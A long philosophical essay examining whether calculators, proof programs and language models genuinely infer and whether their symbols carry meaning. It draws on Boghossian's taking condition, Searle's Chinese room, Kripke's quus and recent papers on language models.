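Adding premises never gets the tortoise to accept Z. The proof program shows why, because its rules are separate from the lines it writes. One of these rules, modus ponens, takes p and "if p then q" and writes q. If we replace this rule with a line stating that q is true whenever p and "if p then q" are true, the line is true, but the program no longer has the rule it needs to use it.

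Suppose that taking P to support Q is a belief. The obvious way for the thinker to use this belief is to combine it with P and conclude Q. But that is an inference with two premises, so by the taking condition she must also take the two together to support Q. If that is another belief, she needs another inference to use it, and so on.

Making the belief more general doesn't help. Valaris imagines someone who believes that if she may rationally believe p and "if p then q", she may rationally believe q. To find out whether Socrates is mortal, she has to apply this general rule to him. She reasons that she may believe that he is human and that if he is human he is mortal, so she may believe that he is mortal. But applying the rule this way requires modus ponens, which is the ability we wanted to explain.

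Boghossian used to think that the regress couldn't be stopped, but his 2018 paper gives two answers. He says that the thinker comes to take the premises to support the conclusion by *intuition* rather than inference, when it vividly strikes her that if such premises are true, the conclusion must be. He also says that this taking can lead her to the conclusion without a further inference, and compares her to a tennis player who intends to hit a backhand if the ball comes to his left and a forehand if it comes to his right. The general intention guides the player's strokes, and he doesn't have to deduce anything from it during the rally.

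Valaris offers a case against the first answer. Tom believes that certain spots are the mark of a demon and that people who have them will soon die. He sees them on Bob's face and concludes that Bob will soon die. The spots are actually a symptom of advanced disease, so they do support Tom's conclusion, and it seems to Tom that they do. Yet his belief is unjustified, because it's irrational of him to take the spots as evidence. Valaris argues that takings must therefore be open to rational criticism, which mere seemings are not. Boghossian could reply that Tom's taking rests on his other beliefs, and that only the most basic takings have to come from intuition.

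If, as the second answer says, a general intention can produce the right stroke without an inference, then perhaps the two beliefs about rain can produce the belief about the streets without the thinker taking them to support it. Boghossian would say that we'd then have no way to tell the rain case from the depressive's. Wright (2012) agrees with Boghossian that moving the process below conscious thought won't help as long as we keep the taking condition, but concludes that we should drop the condition.

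### Following a rule, or being ready to revise

Many philosophers think that the reasoner follows a rule. According to Valaris, Boghossian's 2014 paper accepts rule-following as a basic mental capacity that we can't analyse further. That stops the regress, but at a price, since it leaves unexplained the thing that was supposed to separate inference from association. (Saul Kripke's doubt about whether any fact settles which rule someone follows is a further difficulty.)

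The philosopher John Broome tries to state a rule that a reasoner can follow without thinking about her own beliefs: "From p and (if p then q), to derive q." Valaris objects that "derive" can only mean "come to believe by reasoning", so the rule is still about beliefs. But a reasoner is usually thinking about Socrates or the number 6, not about her beliefs. If we remove beliefs from the rule, it becomes a statement about which truths follow from which, not an instruction to do anything.

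Valaris prefers to explain inference without appealing to rules. On his view, understanding a statement means knowing which possibilities would make it true, and the point of reasoning is to rule out the others. Jevons's machine does something similar when it removes the combinations that the premises exclude. But Valaris's reasoner *recognizes* that a possibility conflicts with what she has accepted, which he compares to recognizing a face. The machine's levers drop the combination whether or not anything recognizes the conflict.

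On another view, following a rule is just being disposed to think in accordance with it. Valaris replies that such a disposition doesn't explain why someone draws modus ponens conclusions, because we need to know why the pattern makes sense from her point of view. Mark Richard, whom Boghossian quotes, places the disposition in how you treat a conclusion once you have it. Suppose the light won't go on, and it occurs to you that you probably pulled the wire loose when you changed the bulb. You neither directed nor were aware of the process that produced this thought, but you can still accept, reject or check the conclusion, so it's fair to hold you responsible for keeping it. Richard thinks most adult inference is like this.

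Boghossian points out that you were presumably wondering why the light wouldn't go on, so your thinking had an aim from the start. Another, simpler problem is that we can reconsider any belief, wherever it came from. The depressive could ask himself whether there is really so much suffering, but this wouldn't turn his association into an inference. Readiness to revise explains why we are responsible for our beliefs, but not how inferred beliefs differ from other beliefs.

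### Rules built into the system

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum start from psychology, and think that philosophers have paid too much attention to slow, conscious thinking. They cite an experiment by Reverberi and colleagues in which subjects saw a sentence of the form "if p then q" for two and a half seconds. Then p appeared for 50 milliseconds between masking images, too briefly for them to notice it. This made q easier to process, but when the hidden item was q, p did not become easier. If the subjects had merely associated p with q after reading them together, one would expect some effect in both directions, so they seem to have performed modus ponens without knowing it.

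In another experiment, by Handley and colleagues, people judged either whether a conclusion followed from its premises or whether it was believable. They judged validity more quickly and accurately than believability. When a valid argument had an absurd conclusion, such as that a feather is heavy, its validity interfered with judgments of believability, but believability hardly interfered with judgments of validity.

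Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum therefore define a *bare inferential transition*, which doesn't require a taking. A transition from mental state A to mental state B is inferential if and only if:

1. A and B are *discursive*, which means that they have parts combined in a definite way, as the words in a sentence are. A picture of a banana isn't discursive, because there is no one right way to cut it up.
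2. There is a rule built into the system such that A fits the "if" part of the rule, and B the "then" part, because of how A and B are put together.
3. No intervening factor is responsible for the transition.

A rule is *built into* a system if, other things being equal, whenever the system has a state that fits the first part of the rule, it produces one that fits the second. The system doesn't need to contain a statement of the rule, so Carroll's regress never starts. Modus ponens is built into the proof program in this way.

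The rule must also be a logical one, which applies whatever the subject. A system that always went from "it is raining" to "the streets are wet" would be following a rule but not inferring. Someone who moves straight from "apples are red" to "apples are coloured" isn't inferring either. To infer it, she must also think "if something is red, it is coloured", and then a general rule can take her from those two thoughts to the conclusion. The definition still allows invalid rules, such as a built-in rule that goes from q and "if p then q" to p.

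Boghossian objects that accounts of this type leave out the thinker's reasons. He accepts that transitions sensitive to content may be all we mean by "inference" in animals, vision and machines, but he is interested in a process for which we can call someone rational or irrational. Munroe (2023), in *What's So Special About Reasoning?*, explains that Boghossian treats reasoning as an *epistemic* kind, defined by its role in justifying beliefs, while Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum treat it as a *cognitive* kind, defined by its role in a theory of how minds work. So they are largely answering different questions. It would still be awkward for Boghossian if the process that justifies the belief about the streets turned out to be the same one that occurs below awareness in Reverberi's subjects.

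### Inference as an activity with an aim

Conor McHugh and Jonathan Way, who reject the taking condition, offer another account in *What is Reasoning?* (2018). They hold that reasoning has a built-in aim, roughly as clocks have the purpose of telling the time. The aim is to arrive at fitting attitudes, which for beliefs means, at least roughly, true ones. This explains why reasoning can be good or bad, whereas the depressive's association can't be either, because it has no aim that it could fail to achieve.

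Defining reasoning by its aim also covers Jack, who wants to find Jill and needn't have any view about what supports what. But someone who wants to know whether 6 is a perfect number might consult a book or wait for the answer to occur to her, and she wouldn't be reasoning in either case, even though she has the right aim. The account also needs a condition on how one attitude leads to the next, and it's hard to add one without again requiring the thinker to follow a rule or take her premises to support her conclusion.

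The search program is for finding perfect numbers only because a programmer wanted it to be, so the aim is the programmer's. It is less clear whose aim a language model's steps serve. After reinforcement learning, the steps it writes are there because such steps tended to lead to correct answers, much as a heart valve is there because it stops blood flowing back. Someone who thinks natural selection can give an organ a purpose that no one intended has some reason to say the same about training.

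### Persons, subsystems and programs

Hermann von Helmholtz, a nineteenth-century physicist and physiologist, said that vision depends on unconscious inferences, because the visual system has to work out a three-dimensional scene from flat images. Psychologists still talk this way. Most philosophers would say that such inferences are *subpersonal*, meaning that a part of the person carries them out, and she has no access to the grounds or control over the result. Valaris gives the example of reading emotions in faces. Misreading someone's expression is more like a visual illusion than a piece of bad reasoning, whereas people can fairly call you irresponsible for drawing a hasty conclusion from evidence you have considered.

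Boghossian argues that machines don't make inferences because they aren't responsible for their reasoning. In inference, he says, the thinker makes the premises her basis for the conclusion, we can assess that basis as good or bad, and we can hold her responsible for how well she reasoned. We can also call someone's digestion good or bad, but she isn't responsible for it because she doesn't control it. We don't hold machines responsible for their reasoning, but at most the people who design, build or use them. He also denies that the piping plover makes inferences, although this bird pretends to have a broken wing to lure predators from its nest and stops doing so for animals it has learned are harmless.

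Boghossian says that he is stipulating which sense of "inference" interests him, so this is not a discovery about machines. The argument also depends on a practice that could change, and blame isn't a good guide to what happened in a thinker. We hardly blame a four-year-old for reasoning badly, but Jack's conclusion about the tree is still an inference. The better part of the argument is its requirement of control, which means that the thinker could have done otherwise *if she had thought it desirable*. A language model that picks its tokens partly at random could have printed something else, but only by chance. The stepwise model comes closer to control when it drops a search that starts at 6 because it has written that the smaller numbers are missing.

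A program's steps may be neither personal nor subpersonal. Vision is subpersonal because there is a person whose vision it is, but the search program isn't part of any larger thinker unless we count its user, as Munroe's work suggests we sometimes should. Someone multiplying 15 by 6 in her head might judge that 6 × 5 is 30 and 6 × 10 is 60, so the answer is 90. People trained on the Japanese abacus can instead imagine moving its beads, following the same rules they use to move real ones. Munroe argues that if the imagined beads are part of how someone arrives at her belief, the real ones are too. But the abacus user carries out every step herself. Someone who runs the search program doesn't do any of the divisions and may not know how they work, so for her the program is more like a trusted witness than an abacus.

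When a language model's computation includes an inference, the inference may be made by a part of the model rather than by the model itself. A model could contain a circuit that performs modus ponens and still not infer anything itself, just as we don't work out the depth of a scene ourselves because our visual system does it for us.

| Machine | Takes the premises to support the conclusion | Ready to revise the conclusion | Built-in logical rule | Aim |
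|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed display | No | No | No | Only its maker's |
| Table | No | No | No | Only its maker's |
| Search program | No | No | Doubtful | Only its maker's |
| Proof program | No | No | Yes, if its lines count as thoughts | Only its maker's |
| One-pass model | Probably not | Not while it answers | Unknown | Perhaps one from training |
| Stepwise model | Disputed | Yes, if its checking is genuine | Unknown | Perhaps one from training |

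The table has a rule, but like the rule about rain and streets, it depends on the particular content of each row. The search program is a doubtful case because its rules work on the parts of its numerals, but they are rules of arithmetic and not of logic in general. The proof program does best on the architectural account and fails the others, which illustrates how little that account has to do with judgment or control. Boghossian would put "No" in the first column for all six.

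### Do language models only associate?

*How LLMs Might Think* (Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager, 2026) begins with an argument by Daniel Stoljar and Zhihe Vincent Zhang that language models don't think. According to the argument, a model that thinks would be rational, meaning that most of its inferences would be correct. But its premises would only ever be about patterns of words, which can't support conclusions about the world, so it would not be rational.

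Gottlieb and colleagues reject the first premise. A teacher who marks a pupil's inference as incorrect doesn't conclude that the pupil made no inference. Making incorrect inferences is still thinking, so even a thoroughly irrational model would be a thinker. This seems right, and it holds on every account of inference they consider.

Their own thesis is that if language models think, they probably *only associate*. The argument relies on a test from psychology. Suppose someone eats lutefisk (a Nordic fish dish), gets sick, and afterwards feels nauseated by the smell. Telling her that someone had poisoned that portion won't help. The association will weaken only through *extinction*, in which she meets the smell repeatedly without getting sick, or *counterconditioning*, in which she comes to connect it with something pleasant. An inference, by contrast, responds to reasons. If you learn that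 bananas are really red and that you have been the victim of an elaborate prank, you stop inferring that a thing is yellow from the fact that it is a banana.

Further pre-training changes what a language model does in a way that looks like extinction. A model trained only on the sentence "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" will continue "sleep" with "furiously" until it has been trained on enough examples of "sleep" followed by other words. Training on human ratings looks like counterconditioning, since low scores gradually make the model less likely to say things like "that's a stupid question". Raising the *temperature*, a setting that makes the choice of tokens more random, doesn't act on any particular transition. The remaining way to change what the model does is to talk to it.

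This last case matters most, because conversation does look like giving reasons. Given the pairs 1 and 3, 2 and 5, and 3 and 7, a model can work out that 4 goes with 9. Gottlieb and colleagues grant that this seems to be non-associative learning. But a consideration can't be someone's reason unless she believes it, and a model's beliefs, if it has any, are standing states that must be stored in its weights. The weights don't change during a conversation, so nothing we tell a model in conversation can be its reason for anything.

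This premise would disqualify people too. A man with severe amnesia may be unable to form lasting memories but still know what a perfect number is. If we tell him that the proper divisors of 496 add up to 496, he can conclude that 496 is perfect. He has reasoned, even if he forgets the exchange a minute later. A mathematician who supposes that there is an odd perfect number in order to refute it can likewise draw consequences from this for weeks without ever believing it. Boghossian explicitly allows inferences from suppositions. Gottlieb and colleagues count momentary judgments as thoughts, so they would need to show that a model can't make even these while it processes a message. If a user tells a model to call a number "perfect" when its proper divisors add up to *more* than the number, and it then answers 12, something other than extinction has altered its step from question to answer.

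### Does training have to enforce logic?

Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, comes at the question from the mathematics of the models. Because a language model predicts each token from a limited stretch of preceding text, it is a *Markov process*, one whose next state depends only on its present state. Højer writes $\kappa(\cdot \mid x)$ for the probabilities that the model gives to possible continuations of a text $x$. If the model were logical, these shouldn't change much when we reword $x$ without changing its logic. For every such rewording $t$ we would want

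$$V\big(\kappa(\cdot \mid x),\ \kappa(\cdot \mid t(x))\big) \leq \epsilon,$$

where $V$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of continuations, and $\epsilon$ is small. For example, "the smallest perfect number" and "the smallest whole number equal to the sum of its proper divisors" should get the same answer. If the model gives "6" a probability of 0.99 after one wording and 0.90 after the other, $\epsilon$ is at least 0.09.

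Højer also wants a conclusion $y$ that follows from $x$ by a given rule to have a probability of at least $1 - \delta$, with $\delta$ small. This can't be right as it stands, because both q and r follow by modus ponens from p, "if p then q" and "if p then r", and they can't both have a probability near 1 of coming next.

His strongest premise is that training doesn't *enforce* any of this. It rewards a model for matching the text it is trained on, so whatever logic the model shows is a regularity that it picked up from the data, with no guarantee that it will hold elsewhere. Højer concludes that we should stop saying that models "reason" and say that they perform "inference", in the statistician's sense of passing from a sample to a generalization. (Philosophers have mostly used the two words interchangeably, so this would confuse them badly.)

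The premise is largely true of pre-training, but nothing guarantees that people are logical either. Højer himself cites Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman for the principle that a rational person's choices shouldn't depend on how the options are described, but they are famous for showing that people's choices often do. Natural selection favored ancestors who survived and had children, which didn't require them to always follow logical rules such as modus ponens. If reasoning requires a guarantee of consistency, then people don't reason, although the proof program does.

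The Markov description doesn't distinguish reasoners from anything else. The proof program's next line depends only on its present state, with each possible line having a probability of 0 or 1, and if physics is roughly right, something similar is true of a brain and its surroundings. Evidence that models are *much* less stable than people when the wording changes would help Højer's case, and his two measures, once repaired, would be a reasonable way to collect it.

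### Is a plausible explanation enough?

Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, discuss *abduction*, Peirce's word for reasoning from an effect to a likely cause, as when you see a wet lawn and suppose that it rained. In its weak form, abduction only proposes a hypothesis, while in its strong form it also picks the best of several. Asked why a car might not start on a cold morning, a language model can suggest a weak battery or thick oil, and then say that the battery is more likely. Floridi and colleagues argue that this looks like a mechanic's reasoning because the model was trained on explanations that people wrote, and that the model is only producing probable words through a *stochastic* process, one that involves chance.

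Randomness can't be what decides whether a model reasons, because a model at temperature zero always picks the most probable token, and nobody thinks that this setting makes it a reasoner. Floridi and colleagues add that whether a process counts as random can depend on how we describe it. Their argument relies more on the claim that models can't discern truth or verify their explanations. A model generates candidate explanations without testing them against the world, and it will generate one even when the right response is "I don't know."

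This is a sensible warning to users, but it is too strong as a condition on reasoning. A detective who works out who must have committed a crime has reasoned, even if she never checks. Weak abduction stops at the hypothesis, and by their own definition it is still abduction. People also confidently explain things they know nothing about, and we count this as reasoning, though bad reasoning.

Floridi and colleagues accept that a model can use a calculator, a search engine or a code interpreter, but they think its need for such help proves their point. By that standard, a person who needs pencil and paper to find the divisors of 8128 isn't reasoning about them either. Even when ordinary code does the divisions for the stepwise model, the model still has to choose a relevant check and change its answer if the result disagrees. An argument that it can't reason would have to be about how it makes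 those choices and changes. Their remaining premise, that a model's words have no connection to the things they stand for, would not disqualify people.

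## Whether the numerals mean anything to the machine

Philosophers complained that the numerals in an adding machine mean nothing to it, decades before Floridi and colleagues made the same complaint about language models and their symbols. The complaint bears on reasoning because it's hard to see how a machine could conclude anything from symbols that mean nothing to it.

The fixed display is the easiest case. Its 6 becomes a room number if someone screws the panel to a hotel door, and a 9 if someone hangs it upside down. The panel stays the same, so its numeral has only *derived intentionality*, meaning that comes from the people who use it. Derived meaning is still meaning, though. Ibn Fallus's list of ten perfect numbers is wrong about the last three, which it couldn't be if it weren't about numbers.

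A person's thought about the number 6 seems to be about 6 without anyone having to interpret it. This is called *original intentionality*. The usual reason for believing in it is that interpreters can give meaning to something only if their own thoughts have meaning, so some thoughts must have meaning that no interpreter gave them. Daniel Dennett, whose intentional stance attributes beliefs to anything whose behaviour they help to predict, denied that even people have original intentionality. But most of the philosophers below assume that people do, and argue over whether a machine could.

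### The Chinese room

The most famous argument that running a program couldn't make symbols mean anything to a machine comes from Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). Searle aimed it at the work of Roger Schank's group at Yale, whose programs answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned, and he storms out without paying. The story leaves out whether he ate it, but a program of this kind can answer that he didn't.

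Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines that he is locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. The rules tell him which characters to hand out in response to which others, and they identify the characters only by shape. The people outside call one batch a story, another batch questions, and the sheets he hands back answers. With good enough rules his answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he has no idea that they concern a hamburger. As premises and conclusion:

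1. If running the right program were enough for understanding Chinese, anyone who ran it would understand Chinese.
2. The man in the room runs the right program.
3. He doesn't understand Chinese.
4. So running the right program isn't enough for understanding Chinese.

A cleverer program wouldn't help, since the man in the room could still follow its rules without understanding the symbols. Searle later stated the underlying idea as three premises: programs are purely formal, minds have contents, and form alone isn't enough for content.

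The man in Searle's room could also follow the search program by hand. The rules would have him write down one character after another, compare rows of marks and cross some out, until he hands out 六, the Chinese numeral for 6. Because the characters come in a fixed order and combine in regular ways, a man who can count may soon guess that he is working through the whole numbers, though he would never guess that a character meant "hamburger". Searle could fairly say that the man recognizes the numbers only because he already understands them from elsewhere. But the example still suggests that the pattern of use fixes more of the meaning of a numeral than of the word "hamburger".

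Searle accepts that some machines can think, because he considers brains to be machines, and he allows that something made of different material might think too. He denies only that a program could be enough by itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* distinguishes this narrow conclusion from the broader one that the human mind isn't a computer-like system. The broader conclusion doesn't follow from the thought experiment, and Searle admits he hasn't shown that his understanding of English involves no symbol manipulation.

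Searle says that he understands German poorly, but that an adding machine understands nothing. In his view, we say that it "knows how" to add only because our tools are extensions of our purposes. He does not object to *weak AI*, which treats computers as useful for simulating thought. On that view, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, a computer's calculation is only "as-if calculation".

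### The system and the robot

Some of Searle's critics reply that the man is only one part of a system, and that the whole system, including the rules, the scratch paper and the stored characters, understands Chinese even though he doesn't. Searle answers that if the man memorized everything and worked outdoors, the whole system would be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand any Chinese.

The man's failure to understand Chinese doesn't quite show that no system inside him understands it, because a person needn't understand everything a system inside her understands, just as she needn't know how to do her visual system's calculations. Searle considers whether the man contains two subsystems, one for each language. He replies that the English one knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only which squiggle follows which. But his critics dispute that very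 claim about the Chinese subsystem.

Searle has a stronger argument when he asks for a positive reason to think that the system understands. If the reason is just that it has the right inputs and outputs with a program in between, he thinks we'll have to say the same of the stomach, which also processes information under some description. His critics could say that nobody can ask a stomach questions about hamburgers. Searle would reply that only the people outside the room see the characters as questions. Although the room doesn't prove that the system fails to understand, the systems reply gives little reason to think that it does understand.

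Other critics want to put the computer inside a robot with a camera and arms, so that its symbols are connected to real objects. Searle points out that this concedes that manipulating symbols isn't enough for understanding. He then imagines himself in the robot's head. Some of the Chinese characters he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he hands out move the arms, but he doesn't know this and still can't understand any of them.

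Again, the man's ignorance proves little, because no nerve cell in a human head knows where its signals come from either. If links between symbols and things can give the symbols meaning, they might do so whether or not anyone inside is aware of the links.

### What connects a numeral with a number?

Hauser and Rapaport took up this question in their exchange over Cal, the pocket calculator. Searle objects that the symbols mean something to us but nothing to the computer, and Hauser finds this hard to assess. If Searle means only that there is nothing it is like for the computer to use the symbols, he is repeating the objection from consciousness. To make a separate objection, he would have to name something else that computers lack, preferably something that other people could check for.

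As Hauser explains it, Fred Dretske's *Machines and the Mental* (1985) holds that a person's word "dog" is about dogs because the sight and sound of actual dogs led her to use it, or could do so. A computer might store the information that dogs are animals as a line in the programming language Prolog, `animal(X) :- dog(X)`, but no dog has ever affected its use of `dog`. In *Minds, Machines and Meaning* (1986), Dretske applies this to sums. He denies that computers deal with numerical information in the true sense, since symbols carry information only if they have some relevance for whatever is manipulating them. On his view, people assign the numbers to the symbols, so the calculator doesn't really add.

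A causal link to something isn't enough for meaning, because smoke has a causal link to fire but can't misrepresent it. In *How to Think about Mental Content*, Egan quotes a later passage in which Dretske says that meaning requires "the capacity to get things wrong". If a numeral meant whatever caused it to appear, no machine could ever print the wrong one.

Hauser thinks Dretske asks for too much even with words like "red". Someone blind from birth can know that fire engines are red and that red is a colour sighted people see. Helen Keller was deaf and blind, and it would be absurd to say that most of the words in her books meant nothing to her. Rapaport adds that she had some causal connections, through touch. So her case shows that the connections can be indirect, but not that a person could do without them.

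Numbers pose a much bigger problem for Dretske's requirement, because nobody has ever seen one and they don't cause anything. The only plausible version Hauser can think of is that someone who means two by "2" must be able to apply the numeral to pairs of things, as in counting. But a person cut off from all outside sensation could still count her breaths, or the times she carried a digit while adding in her head. Hauser says that if this kind of counting is enough to link her numerals to numbers, then Cal's numerals also mean numbers, as long as Cal can count key presses and rounds of a loop.

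Rapaport points out that Cal is only a pocket calculator and can't count either of these. But he thinks Cal has a suitable link anyway, an idea he credits to Stuart Shapiro. The keys and the display bear numerals, the numbers are data structures inside, and Cal connects the two, just as it connects the "+" key with an operation in its wiring. He grants that one could also call the internal structures numerals, but doesn't think this matters.

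It seems to matter whether the numerals mean anything to Cal. If Cal only connects numerals with other numerals, it's like a Chinese dictionary written in Chinese, which wouldn't help the man in the room.

By Hauser's standard the search program does better than Cal. Its variable `n` starts at 1 and goes up by 1 on each pass through the loop, so it always equals the number of candidates tried so far, including the current one. When the program prints 6, it has just tried its sixth candidate. The version that starts with `n = 6` also prints 6, but it has tried only one candidate, so `n` no longer matches the number tried. The numeral in the original program therefore keeps count of something, but an odometer also keeps count of the turns of a wheel, and few people would say that it means anything by its digits.

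### Perfect and kerfect numbers

We can set aside meaning and ask only which property the search program is looking for. The answer seems obvious, but it's hard to say what makes it true.

Let $N$ be the largest whole number that the computer could ever hold in its memory, and define a new property. A number $n$ is *kerfect* if

$$n \le N \ \text{ and } \ s(n) = n, \quad \text{or} \quad n > N.$$

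A number is kerfect if it is either perfect or greater than $N$, the largest number the computer could ever test. Every verdict the program gives is therefore correct for both "perfect" and "kerfect", so why say that it looks for perfect numbers rather than kerfect ones?

The machine's past and future outputs don't help, since they fit both rules. The code doesn't obviously help either. We read `%` as an instruction to find a remainder for numbers of any size, but the code is itself made of symbols, and what the computer does with `%` also fits a rule that changes beyond $N$.

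We can't show that the program was finding perfect numbers by saying it would have found more of them with more memory, because a computer with more memory is a different computer. We can describe one larger computer that goes on finding perfect numbers and another that matches it up to $N$ but then goes on in the kerfect way. To say which of them continues what the small computer was doing, we'd already have to know what it was doing.

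This trick depends on the two properties differing only in cases the computer can't reach. Another kind of reinterpretation applies even to the smallest cases. Computers contain circuits that take two inputs and output a high voltage only when both inputs are high. We can read a high voltage as 1 and a low one as 0, or the other way round.

| Input voltages | Output voltage | Reading high as 1 | Reading high as 0 |
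|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0, 0 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |
| low, high | low | 0, 1 gives 0 | 1, 0 gives 1 |
| high, low | low | 1, 0 gives 0 | 0, 1 gives 1 |
| high, high | high | 1, 1 gives 1 | 0, 0 gives 0 |

If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the same circuit computes "and" or "or" depending on which of its physical states we read as 1. Nothing in the circuit makes one reading more correct than the other.

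According to *Interpretational Semantics*, to add is "to be described by the plus function". A calculator doesn't contain any numbers, so we must match its buttons and display with numbers before we can describe it this way. Egan warns that such mappings are easy to find, as the table shows. If a circuit computed every function that could describe it, this one would compute both "and" and "or" at the same time.

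### Kripke on machines that break down

Saul Kripke made this kind of problem famous in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). He defines a function, *quus*, which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise. Someone who has never added larger numbers says that by "plus" he has always meant addition. All his past answers fit both functions, so Kripke asks what fact about him makes it true that he meant addition rather than quus.

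Kripke argues that building a machine that embodies the right function wouldn't settle the matter, because any actual machine is finite, which leaves room for functions like quus, and because machines break down. Suppose a worn circuit makes the search program's computer count 4 as a divisor of 6. We'd call this a malfunction, but the computer has done what any computer in that physical condition does, and we could just as well say that it correctly computed some other function. It has malfunctioned only if it was supposed to do something else. Kripke says that this depends on what the designer intended, and an unusual designer might have wanted the circuit to wear out at that point.

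This is a problem for Dretske. If meaning requires the capacity to be wrong, and a machine is wrong only by its designer's standard, then its meanings come from the designer.

But Kripke's argument is mainly about people, so appealing to the designer only postpones the problem. If nothing about the designer settles whether she meant "perfect" or "kerfect", her intentions can't settle it for the machine. Kripke's own answer, which he finds in Wittgenstein, is to look at the community. We say that a child means addition by "plus" once her answers agree with ours often enough, and we correct her when they don't. A person considered apart from any community would have no more claim to mean addition than the machine does.

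### Do only people really add?

James Ross drew a much stronger conclusion in *Immaterial Aspects of Thought* (1992). His argument is roughly this:

1. No physical process is definitely an instance of one function, such as addition, and not of some other function that fits it equally well.
2. When people add, or reason by modus ponens, what they do is definitely that and nothing else.
3. So this part of human thinking isn't wholly physical.

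It also follows that machines, which are wholly physical, only simulate adding. Ross defends the second premise by saying that we can't coherently deny it. Someone who claims that people merely come close to adding must know what real adding is to say what people fall short of.

That shows that people can tell addition from its rivals when the question comes up. It is less clear whether it shows anything about the ordinary sums people do without considering any rivals. If a shopkeeper did a sum this morning and had never thought of quus, what made her sum plus rather than quus?

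The most common reply to arguments like this is that they apply equally to brains. A brain is finite, tires and makes mistakes, and everything that happens in it fits both addition and some function like quus. Ross accepts this, so he thinks a brain alone couldn't add. Anyone who believes that people are wholly physical needs a different answer. Perhaps some physical facts determine which function a brain computes, but then similar facts might determine it for a calculator. Or perhaps nothing determines it and people add anyway, in which case a calculator can too. Searle can't easily use Ross's argument, because Searle thinks physical features of the brain give our thoughts their meaning.

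Other replies look for a fact that settles the matter. The program has a step that finds remainders and a step that adds up divisors, but no step that compares `n` with $N$. A description of what it computes should match its working parts, and "kerfect" involves a limit that no part corresponds to. This is a good reason to prefer "perfect", although a determined sceptic will say that it assumes we know how to describe the parts. It doesn't help with the "and" circuit, because both readings match the parts equally well. For that circuit, we have to look at the keys and screen connected to it and at the people who use them.

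Others appeal to history, arguing that if natural selection or training can give a thing a purpose, it can malfunction without a designer. But no history of selection or training distinguishes perfect numbers from kerfect ones, since none has involved numbers beyond $N$.

In his *Remarks on the Foundations of Mathematics*, Wittgenstein asks whether a calculating machine calculates. He imagines one that came into existence by accident and gives the product of 25 and 20 when an animal walks over its keys. He wants to say that mathematical signs must also be used "in mufti" (in civilian clothes), as when people count apples. Without such a use, the accidental machine is only moving its parts. Similarly, he says that changing one arrangement of chairs into another isn't drawing a conclusion unless the arrangements also have some role in a language.

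A shopkeeper uses the numerals on a calculator outside mathematics all day, but the calculator itself doesn't. With a model that works in steps, it is less clear who uses the numerals. The model might work out that a table needs 6 chairs and then order them itself, without anyone reading the 6 first.

### The dispute over language models

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that words have a literal meaning on a given occasion only if whoever produces them has the right kind of intentions. They conclude that what language models print is meaningless, because the models can't plausibly have such intentions.

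To support the first premise, Hattangadi and Schoubye imagine that Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for the flying animal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment and takes her to be talking about that, but most of us would still judge that what she said is false. So the meaning of "bat" depends on what she intended. "Six is perfect" is ambiguous in much the same way, since it could be about a number or a time for dinner. They then argue more generally that any string of marks could belong to endlessly many possible languages, and that something has to connect the speaker with the conventions of one of them. In Sita's case, they think it's enough that the word comes from her concept of the animal and not from her concept of the equipment. She doesn't need to have any explicit thoughts about conventions.

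They give several reasons for thinking that a language model lacks even this:

- Its tokens often aren't whole words or meaningful parts of words.
- It encodes "bat" as the same list of numbers whichever kind of bat the text is about.
- Its training is in predicting tokens, so any beliefs it has are about which tokens go together.
- The same type of network can learn from images, protein structures or brain scans, and nothing in it indicates that its data is language.

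The point about "bat" holds only for the first stage of processing. Each occurrence of the token starts as the same list of numbers, but the model then mixes in information from the surrounding text, layer by layer. In later layers, "bat" has different numbers in a sentence about caves than in one about cricket. The numbers therefore distinguish the two senses, though this doesn't show that they are *about* animals or equipment.

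Hattangadi and Schoubye's best argument, which doesn't depend on such details, is about an imagined community whose language, English*, has the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If the community's texts had the same statistical properties as ours, a model trained on them would end up with the same weights as one trained on our texts and print the same answers. So the weights alone can't determine what the words mean.

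*Externalists* hold that what a word refers to depends on facts outside the speaker's head. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) imagine Lucie, whose bank turns down her mortgage because a neural network called SmartCredit has given her a score of 550. She asks what makes 550 a measure of her creditworthiness. The bank shows her the network's 10 layers of 128 units and roughly 150,000 connections, but this doesn't help, because the same network could have predicted people's favourite films if it had been trained on other data. The relevant difference is in its history. Its designers trained it on millions of old cases until its scores came close to those of human credit assessors.

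Hattangadi and Schoubye quote the principle that Cappelen and Dever propose for names: a system can denote the "dominant causal source" of a body of information it received in training. They object that if most of the training text using the name "Muhammad" concerns a famous boxer, a model that tells another Muhammad his credit score would be talking about the boxer. The principle fits numerals badly because, as Hauser argued against Dretske, the number 6 isn't the causal source of anything. The model was trained on people's use of "6".

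Another externalist view, which Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen defended in 2024, suits numerals better. In their example, as Hattangadi and Schoubye retell it, Lucy has never heard of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano until she reads on an unreliable web page that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. She repeats this to her teacher. Her statement is false, because Gödel proved it, but it is still about Peano. Although her only belief about him is wrong, she got his name from a community that uses it to refer to him. Mandelkern and Linzen think that a language model could belong to the community in the same way, because the marks in its training data have a history of meaningful use.

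Hattangadi and Schoubye answer with a point of Kripke's. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark isn't referring to the emperor. To refer to the same thing with a name as the people you got it from, you must intend to use it as they do, and Hattangadi and Schoubye don't think a model can intend this. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that such an intention must require very little, since otherwise many ordinary speakers would lack it too, and that they know of no clear argument that a model couldn't have one. The disagreement is then mostly about how little such an intention requires.

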